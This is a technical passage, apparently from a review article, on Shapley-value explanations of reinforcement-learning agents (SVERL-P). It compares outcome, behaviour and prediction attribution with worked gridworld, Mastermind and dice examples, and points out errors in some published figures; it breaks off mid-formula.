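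Beechey and colleagues found a negative contribution of the same sort in Taxi, a standard test problem in which the agent drives to a passenger, picks them up and takes them to a destination. In one state, the taxi is still on its way to the passenger. The 2023 paper reports that seeing the destination there lowers the expected return, because an agent that knows the destination but not where the passenger is becomes more likely to head for the destination. (Some unopened squares in Minesweeper also have negative contributions, though their meaning is less obvious.)

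A negative contribution therefore depends on the removal rule as well as the environment. An agent that always went North when it saw only $y = 1$ would lose nothing in state 2, although it would never leave state 1.

### From action probabilities to return

For states that the agent cannot enter twice in one episode, a shortcut uses the action-value function $Q^\pi(s, a)$. This is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its full policy from then on.

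If the agent never returns to $s$, the missing features affect exactly one decision. Everything after that decision is the same for all coalitions, so

$$v_s(C) = \sum_a \pi_C(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s, a).$$

The $Q$ values don't depend on $C$. The game is therefore a weighted sum of simpler games, one per action, in which the value of a coalition is the probability that the agent takes that action. Write $\phi_i^a$ for feature $i$'s Shapley value in the game for action $a$, which is its behaviour attribution. The linearity axiom then gives

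$$\phi_i(v_s) = \sum_a Q^\pi(s, a)\, \phi_i^a.$$

A feature's share of the return equals each action's value times the feature's share of that action's probability, summed over all actions. This identity follows from Beechey and colleagues' definition and the linearity axiom alone, though they do not state it.

At the second junction, in state (L, 2), direction's share of the action probability is 0.25 for turning left and −0.25 for turning right. A left turn is worth 9 and a right turn −1, so direction contributes $0.25 \times 9 - 0.25 \times (-1) = 2.5$, which matches the earlier result. At the first junction, the shares are the same size, but both turns are worth 8, so direction contributes $0.25 \times 8 - 0.25 \times 8 = 0$.

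Because action probabilities always sum to 1, a feature's contributions to them sum to 0 across actions. Adding the same amount to every $Q$ value therefore does not change the feature's credit. A feature gains credit by moving probability from worse actions to better ones, in proportion to how much better they are.

State 5 of the gridworld is a less symmetrical example. The agent never goes there by itself, but a user could place it there and ask what the coordinates contribute. Moving north leads straight to a goal, for a return of 9. Moving east leads to state 4 and then to the goal, for a return of 8. Neither move brings the agent back to state 5.

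If the agent sees only $x = 1$, it mistakes the square for state 1 and goes East. If it sees only $y = 3$, it mistakes the square for state 4 and goes North. If it sees neither, it goes North with probability 6/7. If it sees both, the values match no state that it visits, but the framework requires $\pi_{\mathcal{F}}$ to be the original policy, which goes North.

Revealing $x$ first lowers the probability of going North by 6/7, while revealing it second leaves the probability unchanged. The average of these two changes is $-3/7$. The probability of going East changes by $3/7$ on average, so with returns of 9 for North and 8 for East, $x$ contributes $9 \times (-3/7) + 8 \times (3/7) = -3/7$ to the expected return. The same calculation gives $4/7$ for $y$. The two contributions add up to $1/7$, which is the difference between the return of 9 with both coordinates visible and the average return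 of $62/7$ with neither visible.

The identity is exact in noughts and crosses, Minesweeper and the code-breaking game Mastermind, because every move adds something to the board and no position can recur in a game. If some moves are unavailable, the action shares must be calculated from the rescaled probabilities. The identity also reduces computation. The definition requires the expected return of a different policy for each of the 65,536 coalitions on a Minesweeper board. The identity still requires the action probabilities for every coalition, but it requires return estimates for at most 16 actions.

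### When the agent can return to the state

The shortcut fails in state 1 of the gridworld, where a wrong move leaves the agent in the same square. The value of East is 6. The value of North is 5, because $Q^\pi$ is defined so that the agent wastes one move, then observes the full state and goes East. The shares of the probability of going East are $16/21$ for $x$ and $2/21$ for $y$, so the shortcut would give contributions of about 0.76 and 0.10. The correct contributions are 4 and 2. The ratio between them is also wrong, at eight to one instead of two to one.

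A standard result about pairs of policies, the performance difference lemma, shows what the shortcut leaves out. As *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) formulates it, the gap in return between two policies is a sum over states, in which each term multiplies the frequency of visits by the change in action probabilities and by the actions' values. The local measure compares two policies that differ only in $s$, so a single state remains in the sum:

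$$V^\pi(s) - v_s(C) = N_C \sum_a \big[\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_C(a \mid s)\big]\, Q^\pi(s, a).$$

$N_C$ is the expected number of times the agent is in $s$, including the first, if it sees only the features in $C$ there. With discounting, a visit $t$ steps after the first counts as $\gamma^t$ of a visit, as in the version of the lemma in *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023).

If the agent cannot return to the state, $N_C$ is 1 for every coalition and the shortcut works. But in state 1, $N_C$ is 7 with neither coordinate visible, 3 with only $y$ visible, and 1 whenever $x$ is visible. With neither visible, the agent loses an average of 6/7 of a move per decision and makes seven such decisions, so it loses 6 moves in total. Beechey and Şimşek allow for this when they approximate local contributions with neural networks. They also weight action values by action probabilities and sum them,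 but their action values depend on the coalition.

The shortcut gives the contributions we would get if the agent could not observe the coordinates for one decision and could then observe them again. It is more useful for studying a momentary sensor glitch, while the SVERL-P definition is more useful for a sensor that fails whenever the robot stands in a certain spot.

The gap between the two can be very large. Suppose that episodes start in state 1 with probability $q$ instead of 1/2, with the same grid and the same policy. State 1 now accounts for a fraction $q/(q + 3)$ of the agent's decisions, so an agent that sees neither coordinate needs $1 + 3/q$ tries to leave it. With only $y$ visible, it needs $1 + 1/q$. The contributions are $2/q$ for $x$ and $1/q$ for $y$. At $q = 1/2$ these are 4 and 2, as before, but at $q = 0.01$ they are 200 and 100, even though no return in this task can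 exceed 9. If the agent lost the coordinates for only one decision, the two contributions would always total less than 1.

A large local contribution can therefore mean that the state is rare and that the agent's usual actions don't work there, even if each mistake carries only a small penalty. Discounting limits the effect. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, an endless run of −1 rewards adds up to only −10.

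Repeated visits also matter when estimating these returns by simulation. Beechey and colleagues suggest drawing a matching state at random and acting as the original policy would there, drawing again every time the agent is in $s$. Drawing again is essential because, with only one draw per episode, an agent in state 1 with neither coordinate visible would draw one of the other squares six times out of seven and then push North forever.

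### Continuous states

Many agents have features that vary continuously, such as a robot's joint angles and speeds. Such an agent almost never returns to exactly the same state unless it comes to a complete stop. When it doesn't return, the shortcut applies, but the local measure has a weakness: only one decision uses the partial view, and that decision may have little effect on expected return.

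Suppose a robot chooses an action 50 times a second. If it loses its speed reading in one exact state, it acts on poor information for only a fiftieth of a second, and the return will barely change unless the robot was about to fall. The local contribution of speed will therefore be close to zero in nearly every state, even if the robot could not stay upright for two seconds without the reading. Doubling the number of decisions per second would roughly halve the contributions, although the robot and its task would be the same.

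Estimating such contributions is also difficult, because conditional removal depends on the occupancy distribution. Beechey and colleagues extend the definitions to continuous actions but give no worked example, since they consider estimation in continuous state spaces beyond the scope of their work. Beechey and Şimşek call this estimation a key challenge, because in high-dimensional problems an agent's recorded experience covers the possible states only sparsely. They suggest training a model of the occupancy distribution to fill the gaps. Such a model would improve the estimate of $\pi_C$, but the agent would still act on the partial view for only one decision.

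One remedy is to remove the features throughout a region around $s$, so that the robot has no speed reading while it is there. The user must choose the size of the region, which affects the contributions. If the region covers every state, the local measure becomes a global one.

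## How is a variable's contribution across all states calculated?

The global form of SVERL-P measures a feature's contribution by hiding features from the agent in every state, so that the agent has to do the whole task with partial information. This resembles a robot with a broken sensor, which usually stays broken wherever the robot goes. Beechey and colleagues defined this measure in 2023, but their 2025 framework fully develops only the local form and leaves wider summaries to future work.

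### The definition

The calculation starts from a single state $s$. The agent follows the partial-information policy $\pi_C$ from there onwards, and the value of the coalition $C$ is the return it can expect:

$$v^{\text{glob}}_s(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_C}[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,].$$

In the local version, $\pi_C$ applied only in $s$. The Shapley formula now gives each feature a share $\phi_i(v^{\text{glob}}_s)$, which covers everything that happens after $s$ but still depends on where the agent started. To remove that dependence, the global contribution averages the shares over the occupancy distribution:

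$$\Phi_i = \sum_s p^\pi(s)\,\phi_i(v^{\text{glob}}_s).$$

We can also average the returns across states first and then apply the Shapley formula once, because Shapley values satisfy the linearity axiom. This is convenient in simulation because each run can start from a state drawn at random from the agent's experience, and we don't have to compute separate shares for every state.

The measure is based on what happens when an agent acts normally until a randomly chosen decision, then permanently loses the ability to observe some features. The global contributions add up to the return the agent would lose on average, from that decision onwards, if it could no longer observe any of the features.

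### The gridworld with coordinates hidden everywhere

In the five-state gridworld, the agent's action probabilities for each coalition are the same as in the local calculation, but hidden coordinates now stay hidden after the agent leaves the starting square. If it starts in state 1 and sees neither coordinate, it needs an average of seven tries to move East, as before, and then 7/6 tries in each of states 2, 3 and 4. Its expected return is therefore $10 - 7 - 3 \times 7/6 = -0.5$, compared with 0 in the local calculation.

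If the agent sees only $y$, it needs on average three tries in state 1, one and a half in state 2, and one in each of the others, so its return from state 1 is 3.5. If it sees $x$, with or without $y$, it wastes no moves.

| Starting state | Neither visible | $x$ only | $y$ only | Both visible | Share of $x$ | Share of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 6 | 3.5 | 6 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 7 | 6.5 | 7 | 1/2 | 0 |
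| 3 | 7.67 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 8.83 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

The occupancy distribution gives state 1 a weight of 1/7 and each of the others 2/7. The global contributions are therefore

$$\Phi_x = \tfrac{1}{7}(4.5) + \tfrac{2}{7}\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac16 + \tfrac1{12}\right) = \tfrac{6}{7} \approx 0.86, \qquad \Phi_y = \tfrac{1}{7}(2) + \tfrac{2}{7}\left(0 + \tfrac16 + \tfrac1{12}\right) = \tfrac{5}{14} \approx 0.36.$$

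For the same grid and policy, Beechey and colleagues published different figures, 1.43 for $x$ and 0.64 for $y$, which do not follow from their definitions. Swapping the weights of states 1 and 2 in the final average gives 10/7 and 9/14, which round to the published figures. A mistake of that kind is therefore the most likely explanation, though other wrong weights could give the same pair. The 2025 framework gives state 1 a probability of 1/7, as here. After the correction, $x$ still contributes more than $y$, but the published contributions are too large by about two-thirds for $x$ and four-fifths for $y$.

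### Why not just average the local contributions?

A simpler approach would be to average the local contributions over the same distribution. In the gridworld, this gives 5/7 for $x$ and 2/7 for $y$, while the global measure gives 6/7 for $x$ and 5/14 for $y$.

The numbers differ because the global measure lets mistakes accumulate. The performance difference lemma, which gave the local loss as a term for one state, now has a term for every state:

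$$V^\pi(s) - v^{\text{glob}}_s(C) = \sum_{s'} N_C(s, s') \sum_a \big[\pi(a \mid s') - \pi_C(a \mid s')\big]\, Q^\pi(s', a).$$

Here $N_C(s, s')$ is the expected discounted number of times the agent is in $s'$ if it starts in $s$ and sees only the features in $C$ throughout.

In the gridworld, a wrong move delays the agent but never takes it off its route, so the losses in different squares add up. A coordinate's share from a starting square is therefore the sum of its local contributions along the way. From state 1, for example, $x$'s share is $4 + 1/3 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 4.5$.

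In most tasks, mistakes are harder to recover from, and the local contributions can miss the loss entirely. Suppose that a robot crosses a beam in two steps, and that at each step a light shows whether to lean left or right, with the correct direction chosen at random. One wrong lean does no harm, but two in a row make the robot fall and reduce its return by 10. If the light is hidden at only one step, the robot loses nothing, because it leans the right way at the other. The light's local contribution is therefore zero in every state the robot normally visits, and so is the average. If the light is hidden at both steps and the robot guesses, it leans the wrong way twice a quarter of the time and loses 2.5 on average. The light's share is 2.5 from the first step and 0 from the second, so its global contribution is the average, 1.25.

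The same reasoning applies to the robot that chooses an action 50 times a second, whose speed reading had almost no local contribution in any state. The global measure hides the reading until the robot falls over and attributes the whole fall to the missing information. Doubling the number of decisions per second would no longer halve the contribution.

### Which starting states should count?

One could average over the states in which episodes begin instead of over $p^\pi$. Beechey and colleagues considered this but rejected it because it puts too much emphasis on the initial states, which makes it less useful in problems that go on indefinitely.

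An average over initial states is poorly suited to long-running problems. If an agent runs for weeks with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps after the start counts for less than 1% as much as an immediate one, so the average would measure little besides the first few hundred decisions.

In a task with short episodes and no discounting, however, the average over initial states is easy to interpret as the return lost per episode if the features are missing from the start. In the gridworld, this average is 2.5 for $x$ and 1 for $y$. These sum to 3.5, the difference between the agent's usual return per episode (6.5) and its return if it never sees either coordinate (3).

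Because losses simply add up in this grid, we can work out how heavily each measure counts the local contributions from each square.

| Measure | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | $x$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of local contributions | 1/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 5/7 | 2/7 |
| Global, averaged over occupancy | 1/7 | 3/7 | 5/7 | 1 | 6/7 | 5/14 |
| Global, averaged over initial states | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5/2 | 1 |

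The last row is the number of times per episode that the agent normally makes a decision in each square. The middle row gives more weight to states near the end of the route, because a run from any starting square passes through state 4, while only a run from state 1 includes state 1. So in episodic tasks, it's the occupancy average that gives extra weight to late states. Averaging over initial states measures how much a missing sensor would reduce the return per trip. The published measure is better suited to a machine that runs continuously and might lose a sensor at any time.

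Whichever average is used, it favours features that matter often. Beechey and colleagues give an example from driving. Seeing an approaching ambulance may contribute a great deal to performance in the few states where the vehicle has to pull over, whereas road markings may matter more globally because they contribute in many states. As an invented example, suppose an ambulance is present at one decision in 100,000 and failing to see it lowers expected return by 100. Its average local contribution is then 0.001. If road markings contribute 0.05 at half of all decisions, their average is 0.025, or 25 times as much. That ranking makes sense for an authority deciding which parts of the road system to improve, but it would be a poor reason to leave ambulance detection out of a vehicle.

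Rarity doesn't always make a contribution small, though. When a fraction $q$ of gridworld episodes start in state 1, the local contribution of $x$ there is $2/q$. Weighted by how often the agent is in state 1, this contribution adds $2/(q+3)$ to the average, which is 0.57 when $q = 1/2$ and 0.66 when $q = 0.01$. The rarer state 1 is, the more it adds, because an agent that can't see its coordinates gets stuck there for longer. An ambulance doesn't trap a car like this, because it drives past after a few seconds.

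### Averages that are always zero

Averaging the other two kinds of attribution in the same way does not show which features matter most for an agent's actions or its value estimates. For actions, the 2025 framework includes a proof that averaging a feature's contributions to the probability of any action over the occupancy distribution gives zero for every feature and every policy.

The proof is short. In behaviour attribution, the value of a coalition in state $s$ is $\pi_C(a \mid s)$. Conditional removal sorts the states into groups that look alike and replaces each action probability with the mean of its group. Replacing numbers with their group means leaves the overall mean unchanged, so for every coalition

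$$\sum_s p^\pi(s)\,\pi_C(a \mid s) = \sum_s p^\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $C$, so adding a feature to a coalition doesn't change the average. A Shapley value is a weighted sum of such changes, so every feature's Shapley value is zero.

This holds in the gridworld. The contributions of $x$ to the probability of going North are $-16/21$ in state 1, $5/21$ in state 2, and $1/14$ in each of states 3 and 4. With a weight of 1/7 for state 1 and 2/7 for each of the other states, the weighted contributions sum to zero.

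Beechey and colleagues attribute the result to the efficiency axiom, but that axiom alone implies only that the features' averages sum to zero. One feature could still have a positive average and another a negative one. Their formal proof uses the argument about group means, which shows that each average is zero.

Marginal removal does not help either. It calculates the average for a coalition $C$ by combining the visible values from one random state with the hidden values from another, drawn independently. The two states are interchangeable, so $C$ has the same average as the coalition of all the features outside it. In the Shapley formula, each coalition that contains a given feature therefore cancels with one of equal weight that doesn't, so the feature's Shapley value is zero.

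The same proof works for value estimates, with $\hat V^\pi(s)$, the estimated return from $s$, in place of $\pi(a \mid s)$. A passenger who knows only how often each square comes up will estimate a return of 54/7 (about 7.71) in every square. Reading a coordinate raises the estimate in some squares and lowers it in others, but the average estimate remains 7.71.

Outcome attributions do not cancel out when averaged across states. $v_s(C)$ is the return the agent would actually get from $s$ if it behaved differently, not an average of returns from look-alike states, so worse behaviour in one square does not offset anything in another. Under the local measure, the agent's average return is 7.71 with both coordinates visible and 6.71 with neither, so the averaged contributions add up to 1.

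For states that the agent can't enter twice in an episode, the reason is visible in the formula $\phi_i(v_s) = \sum_a Q^\pi(s,a)\,\phi_i^a$, where $\phi_i^a$ is the feature's contribution to the probability of action $a$. Since $\phi_i^a$ averages to zero over states, the average of its product with $Q^\pi$ is a covariance:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi_i(v_S)\big] = \sum_a \operatorname{Cov}\big(Q^\pi(S,a),\ \phi_i^a(S)\big).$$

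A feature has a positive average contribution if it tends to raise an action's probability in the states where that action is worth more. At the two road junctions, direction has local contributions of 0 and 2.5, which average 1.25, even though its effects on the probability of each turn cancel out.

Beechey and colleagues note that averaged outcome contributions can differ from zero, but they say it is unclear whether these averages provide useful insight and leave the analysis to future work. The covariance suggests that the averages measure how well a feature helps the agent suit its actions to the state.

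For behaviour and predictions, they suggest averaging over other sets of states, such as especially important states or states that share a feature value. One could also average over states and actions together, weighting each action by how often the agent takes it. In the gridworld, this means averaging each coordinate's contribution to the probability of the correct move, which gives about 0.22 for $x$ and 0.03 for $y$.

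### SAGE, the counterpart in supervised learning

Researchers who explain prediction models get around the zero average by dividing up a model's accuracy instead of its predictions. Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced the method, SAGE, in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions with Additive Importance Measures* (2020). As Beechey and colleagues describe it, the value of a coalition comes from the model's expected loss, a measure of how far its predictions fall from the truth, when it has only the features in the coalition. If we count a reduction in loss as a gain,

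$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\emptyset(x), y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_C(x), y)\big],$$

where $f_C(x)$ is the prediction from the visible features, $y$ is the correct answer (not the coordinate) and $\ell$ is the loss. By linearity, a feature's global share is the average of its shares for individual inputs.

These shares do not cancel, because overestimates and underestimates both increase the loss. In the gridworld, the passenger's estimate of the return has an average squared error of 1.06 with neither coordinate, 0.57 with $x$ only, 0.10 with $y$ only, and 0 with both. The Shapley values are about 0.29 for $x$ and 0.77 for $y$. The passenger learns more from $y$, which shows how far the agent still has to go. The agent itself gains more from $x$, which it uses to decide when to turn.

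Global SVERL-P and SAGE both measure how much worse a system performs without certain information. SAGE can score each prediction separately and take the mean because a model's predictions don't affect the inputs it receives. But an agent's bad decision can change the states it reaches next. Global SVERL-P therefore has to account for the agent's performance through the end of the task, and can't average local contributions the way SAGE averages prediction scores.

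### Cancellation

An average can hide large local contributions, because positive and negative ones cancel. The local contributions of $y$ in states 2, 3 and 4 cancel, so its average of 2/7 comes entirely from state 1, where the agent makes one decision in seven. A feature that raised expected return by 5 in half of the agent's states and lowered it by 5 in the rest would have an average of zero, the same as a feature the agent never used.

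Averaging absolute values would distinguish these two features, but the results would no longer add up to the return being attributed. It would also only partly fix the global measure, because gains and losses can cancel along the agent's route before averaging. For example, the global contribution of $y$ from state 2 is 0 because seeing only $y$ adds time in state 2 and saves the same amount in states 3 and 4. The local contributions show both effects, so they are worth reporting alongside the global one.

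### An agent that goes elsewhere

A more serious weakness concerns $\pi_C$. Conditional removal weights the matching states by how often the agent visits them when it sees every variable. This is reasonable for the local measure, because the agent still sees every variable in all states except the one being explained. In the global measure, the agent never sees every variable, so it may spend its time in quite different states.

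Hiding both coordinates in the gridworld greatly changes how often the agent has to act in state 1. When it can see both, it makes one-seventh of its decisions there. When it can see neither, it makes an average of 7 decisions per episode, 3.5 of them in state 1, because it gets stuck there. Half of its decisions now call for going East, but it still goes East only one time in seven.

Suppose instead that the agent picked a matching state according to how often it visits each one under its new, partly blind behaviour. The probability $p$ of going East would then have to equal the share of decisions that it makes in state 1:

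$$p = \frac{0.5/p}{0.5/p + 3/(1-p)}.$$

The solution is $p \approx 0.29$, about twice the original 1/7. With neither coordinate visible, the agent's return per episode would rise from 3 to about 4.05, and the return divided between the two coordinates would fall from 3.5 to about 2.45. Nearly a third of the loss attributed to the missing coordinates therefore comes from using weights that no longer match where the agent spends its time.

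The right choice of weights depends on the situation. The original weights suit an agent that has just lost a sensor and has not yet adapted, while the revised weights suit one that has had time to learn which states it now tends to visit. The revised rule is harder to apply because it requires solving an equation like this one for every coalition, and in larger problems the equation might have several solutions or none that is easy to find.

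If the agent reaches states where conditional removal is undefined, the user has to supply a policy for those states, and the choice can dominate the result. For example, if the supplied policy pushes against a wall forever in one such state and there is no discounting, the expected return for that coalition is minus infinity, so the global contributions do not exist.

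## How does this differ from explaining the agent's actions or its value estimates?

Researchers can apply the Shapley formula to an agent's action probabilities or value estimates as well as to its return, changing only the characteristic function. Both alternatives are older than SVERL-P, and they are easier to compute because they don't require calculating how well the agent would do with features hidden.

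| Attribution | Value of coalition $C$ in state $s$ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | $\pi_C(a \mid s)$ | Probability of action $a$ if the agent sees only $C$ |
| Prediction | $\hat V_C(s) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\hat V^\pi(s')$ | Estimate of the return by someone who sees only $C$ |
| Outcome | $v_s(C)$ | Return the agent achieves if it sees only $C$ in $s$ |

All three use conditional removal here. The estimate $\hat V^\pi$ need not be accurate.

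### What the early applications measured

The SHAP package can explain any function that turns a list of features into a number, so a researcher using it on an agent has to choose which function to explain. Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla (2019) chose the action probabilities of a traffic-signal controller. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2020) chose the value function of an agent that handles emergencies in a power grid. He, Aouf and Song (2021) chose the policy of a drone that plans its own path.

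Beechey and colleagues classify the traffic-signal and drone studies as behaviour attribution and the power-grid study as prediction attribution. Schreiber, Ramos and Bazzan (2021) also worked on traffic signals, but they explained the value function rather than the agent's actions.

Some of these researchers gave SHAP the chosen action instead of its probability. This makes sense for a continuous action, such as a steering angle, but not for a discrete one. Suppose North, East, South and West are numbered 0 to 3. If some features are hidden and the agent is equally likely to be in a square where it goes North or one where it goes South, its average action is 1, which is East.

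### Estimated return and actual return

Gridworld-A, from the 2023 paper, is the simplest example of how value attribution fails to capture performance. It has two columns and three rows, and both squares in the top row are goals. As in the five-state gridworld, each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching a goal adds 10. The agent starts in either bottom square with equal probability and always goes North, which is optimal. Its return is 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the middle row, and it spends equal time in all four squares below the goals.

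State 1 is the bottom-left square. An observer who knows neither coordinate estimates a return of 8.5. Learning that $y = 1$, which means the agent is in the bottom row, lowers the estimate to 8. If the observer learns $x$ first, the estimate stays at 8.5 because the left column contains one square from each row. Learning $y$ then lowers it to 8. The prediction contribution of $y$ is therefore −0.5, and that of $x$ is 0.

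But the agent goes North whatever it observes, so it always earns 8 from state 1 and the outcome contributions of both coordinates are zero. Anyone who took the −0.5 as a measure of performance would wrongly conclude that the agent might do better without observing $y$.

We can see where the difference comes from by writing out both characteristic functions for a state that the agent can't enter twice in one episode. If the value estimates are accurate,

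$$v_s(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s')\, Q^\pi(s, a),$$

$$\hat V_C(s) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s')\, Q^\pi(s', a).$$

Both formulas sample a look-alike state $s'$ and use the action the agent would take there. The only difference is that outcome attribution counts what this action earns in the real state $s$, while prediction attribution counts what it earns in $s'$. In Gridworld-A the action is always North, which earns 8 in state 1 but 8.5 on average across the four squares.

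In noughts and crosses, value attribution is wrong in the opposite way. Beechey and colleagues consider an agent that plays crosses perfectly against a minimax opponent, which chooses each move assuming the agent will make its best reply. Every game ends in a draw, which gives a return of 0, while a loss would give −1. In one position, the opponent has two noughts in a line and the agent must mark the bottom-centre square to block.

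The expected return is 0 in every position the agent visits, so no square can change the estimate, and all nine prediction contributions are zero. But if the agent couldn't see the two noughts, it would sometimes mark another square and lose. Outcome attribution gives those two squares the largest contributions.

The two kinds of attribution can have opposite signs. In state 1 of the five-state gridworld, the outcome contributions are 4 for $x$ and 2 for $y$, while the prediction contributions are −1.19 for $x$ and −0.52 for $y$. The prediction contributions are negative because state 1 has the lowest return, so learning both coordinates lowers an observer's estimate from 7.71 to 6.

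These are small, hand-picked examples. For a less selective test, Beechey and colleagues built Gridworld-D, a 10 × 10 grid with 20 randomly placed obstacles and a randomly chosen goal. They computed both kinds of contribution in every state, scaled them to lie between −1 and 1, and found a persistent difference. One random maze is limited evidence, and they don't measure the size of the disagreement, but nothing in the definitions would make the two kinds of contribution agree.

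### Choosing the best action and performing well

Behaviour attribution does not measure a feature's contribution to performance, for a different reason. A feature's contribution to the probability of the best action doesn't show which other actions become less likely, which matters because some mistakes reduce expected return more than others.

Beechey and colleagues show this with Gridworld-C, where the best action is North, East or West depending on the square. In state 5, North is best and East is worst. The $x$ coordinate contributes more than $y$ to the probability of going North, so $x$ seems more important. Yet the two coordinates contribute equally to the return, because $x$ also makes the agent more likely to go East.

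The invented numbers below show how this can happen. Each entry is a coordinate's contribution to the probability of an action, and the last column is the sum of these entries weighted by what each action is worth. (This is the identity from the local calculation, so it assumes that the agent can't return to the state.)

| | North (worth 8) | West (worth 7) | East (worth 6) | Contribution to return |
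|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.1 | 0.2 |
| $y$ | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

In state 2 of Gridworld-C, North is again the best action. The coordinates $x$ and $y$ contribute equally to the probability of going North, but $y$ contributes more to the return. An agent that sees only $x$ in this state becomes more likely to go West, the worst action.

Reporting each feature's contribution to every action would help, but the reader would still need to know what each action is worth. There would also be many numbers to read, up to 256 for a single state on a 16-square Minesweeper board.

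### All three attributions in one game

Beechey and colleagues track the three attributions over an episode of a simplified Mastermind. The agent has three attempts to guess a two-letter code in which each letter is A or B. After each guess, it sees a position clue, which is the number of correct letters in the correct place, and a misplaced clue, the number of correct letters in the wrong place. The reward is −1 for an incorrect guess and 0 for a correct one. The state features are the squares of the board, which record the guesses and clues so far.

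In this episode the code is AB, and the agent guesses AA, then BA, then AB. It always guesses AA first and averages two guesses per game, so half of all its guesses are AA. A quarter are BA, an eighth are AB, and an eighth are BB.

By the efficiency axiom, the contributions in each state sum to the difference in expected return between when the agent sees the whole board and when it sees none of it. The rules of the game and the agent's policy determine these sums.

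| Guess | Behaviour: probability of this guess | Outcome: return achieved | Prediction: estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AA | 0.5 → 1 (+0.5) | −1 → −1 (0) | −0.625 → −1 (−0.375) |
| 2: BA | 0.25 → 1 (+0.75) | −1.125 → −0.5 (+0.625) | −0.625 → −0.5 (+0.125) |
| 3: AB | 0.125 → 1 (+0.875) | −0.875 → 0 (+0.875) | −0.625 → 0 (+0.625) |

The three attributions all differ at the first guess. The squares in the empty bottom row, where the agent will enter its guess, have large positive behaviour contributions because they show that the game is at the opening, where the agent plays AA. Their prediction contributions are large and negative because the agent's prospects are worse at the start than at an average point in the game. Their outcome contributions are zero because every opening guess has the same expected return.

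After the first guess, the position clue is 1, so the code must be AB or BA. This clue has large positive behaviour and outcome contributions because without it, the agent might waste its second guess on AA or BB. But its prediction contribution is large and negative, because a clue of 0 would have left BB as the only possible code, whereas a clue of 1 leaves two, and the agent has an even chance of guessing wrong again.

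By the third guess, only AB is left. The squares that record the previous guess and its clues have high contributions of all three kinds. They lead the agent to choose AB, which earns the best possible return, and they let an observer predict that the agent will succeed.

### When to explain actions or estimates instead

Behaviour attribution is the right tool for explaining why an agent acted as it did, whether or not the action affected its return. Suppose a delivery company wants to know whether its vehicles avoid certain neighbourhoods. If the detours take no extra time, outcome attribution gives the neighbourhood no credit, even though the neighbourhood determines the route. Behaviour attribution also needs no reward function, so it can explain an agent that learned by copying people.

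Prediction attribution suits questions about forecasts, such as why a passenger should expect a long journey or why an agent's value network gives a position a low score. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues treated it mainly as a mistaken way of explaining performance. In their 2025 framework, they accepted it as an explanation in its own right and used a dice game to illustrate how it might be useful.

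In the dice game, an agent rolls two dice and may then re-roll either, both or neither. After each decision the game ends with probability 0.5, and the agent wins 1 if the dice total at least 10. If the dice show 3 and 6, the expected return is 0.67. The estimate of that return is 0.66 with neither die visible, 0.45 with only the 3 visible, and 0.90 with only the 6 visible. The prediction contributions are −0.22 for the 3 and +0.23 for the 6. The best policy re-rolls the 3 and keeps the 6. Beechey and colleagues found that, across all 36 states, a die has a negative contribution if and only if the best policy re-rolls it.

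(They describe this policy as keeping 5s and 6s and re-rolling everything else. Their figure of 0.67 requires one exception, which is that the agent keeps a 4 next to a 6 because the two already total 10. The match between signs and re-rolls still holds.)

One suggestion is that an agent might use prediction contributions to decide which features to change, but this wouldn't work everywhere. In the middle row of Gridworld-A, the $y$ coordinate has a prediction contribution of +0.5, yet the best action is to go North, which changes $y$.

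### What newer methods attribute

Several more recent methods also combine Shapley values with reinforcement learning. Their names don't always make clear what they explain, so it helps to look at the quantity each one divides among the features.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, set out to explain why an agent prefers one action to another, which they argue SVERL-P can't do directly. Their Counterfactual Shapley Values divide up the difference in value between the best action $a^*$ and an alternative $a$:

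$$v(C) = Q^C(s_C, a^*) - Q^C(s_C, a).$$

The values $Q^C$ come from a separate agent trained on only the features in $C$, so the method is a form of prediction attribution that removes features by retraining. By linearity, a feature's share of the difference is its share of the best action's value minus its share of the alternative action's value. A second version averages the difference over all the alternative actions.

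Their first test is a gridworld where moving right is always best. The averaged contributions range from 2.1 to 3.7 for the coordinate that changes when the agent moves right, and from −0.8 to 0.4 for the other. Shi and colleagues see this as evidence that the first coordinate matters more to the decision. But an agent that always moves right needs neither coordinate, so SVERL-P would give both zero, as it does in Gridworld-A.

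Some of the supporting evidence is also weak. To show that ordinary value attribution is misleading, the paper cites three states in which the less relevant coordinate seems to get too large a share of the best action's value, but in its own table those figures belong to the second-best action. For the best action, ordinary value attribution gives the more relevant coordinate the larger share in all nine states.

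The Taxi results raise another problem. When the passenger has arrived but is still in the taxi, the four averaged contributions sum to about −1.5. If the empty coalition has a value of zero, as the paper says it normally does, the sum should equal the best action's average advantage over the alternatives, which can't be negative. The remaining tests, in FrozenLake, Minesweeper and a pendulum task, are worked examples with no independent check on the explanations.

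Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, use prediction attribution to help train an agent. An actor-critic agent learns a policy, called the actor, alongside a value function, called the critic. In their method, RSA2C, the Shapley values divide up the critic's estimate. The actor chooses actions by comparing the current state with stored ones, and the similarity of states $s$ and $s_j$ is

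$$\exp\Big(-\tfrac12 \sum_i w_i\,(s_i - s_{j,i})^2\Big),$$

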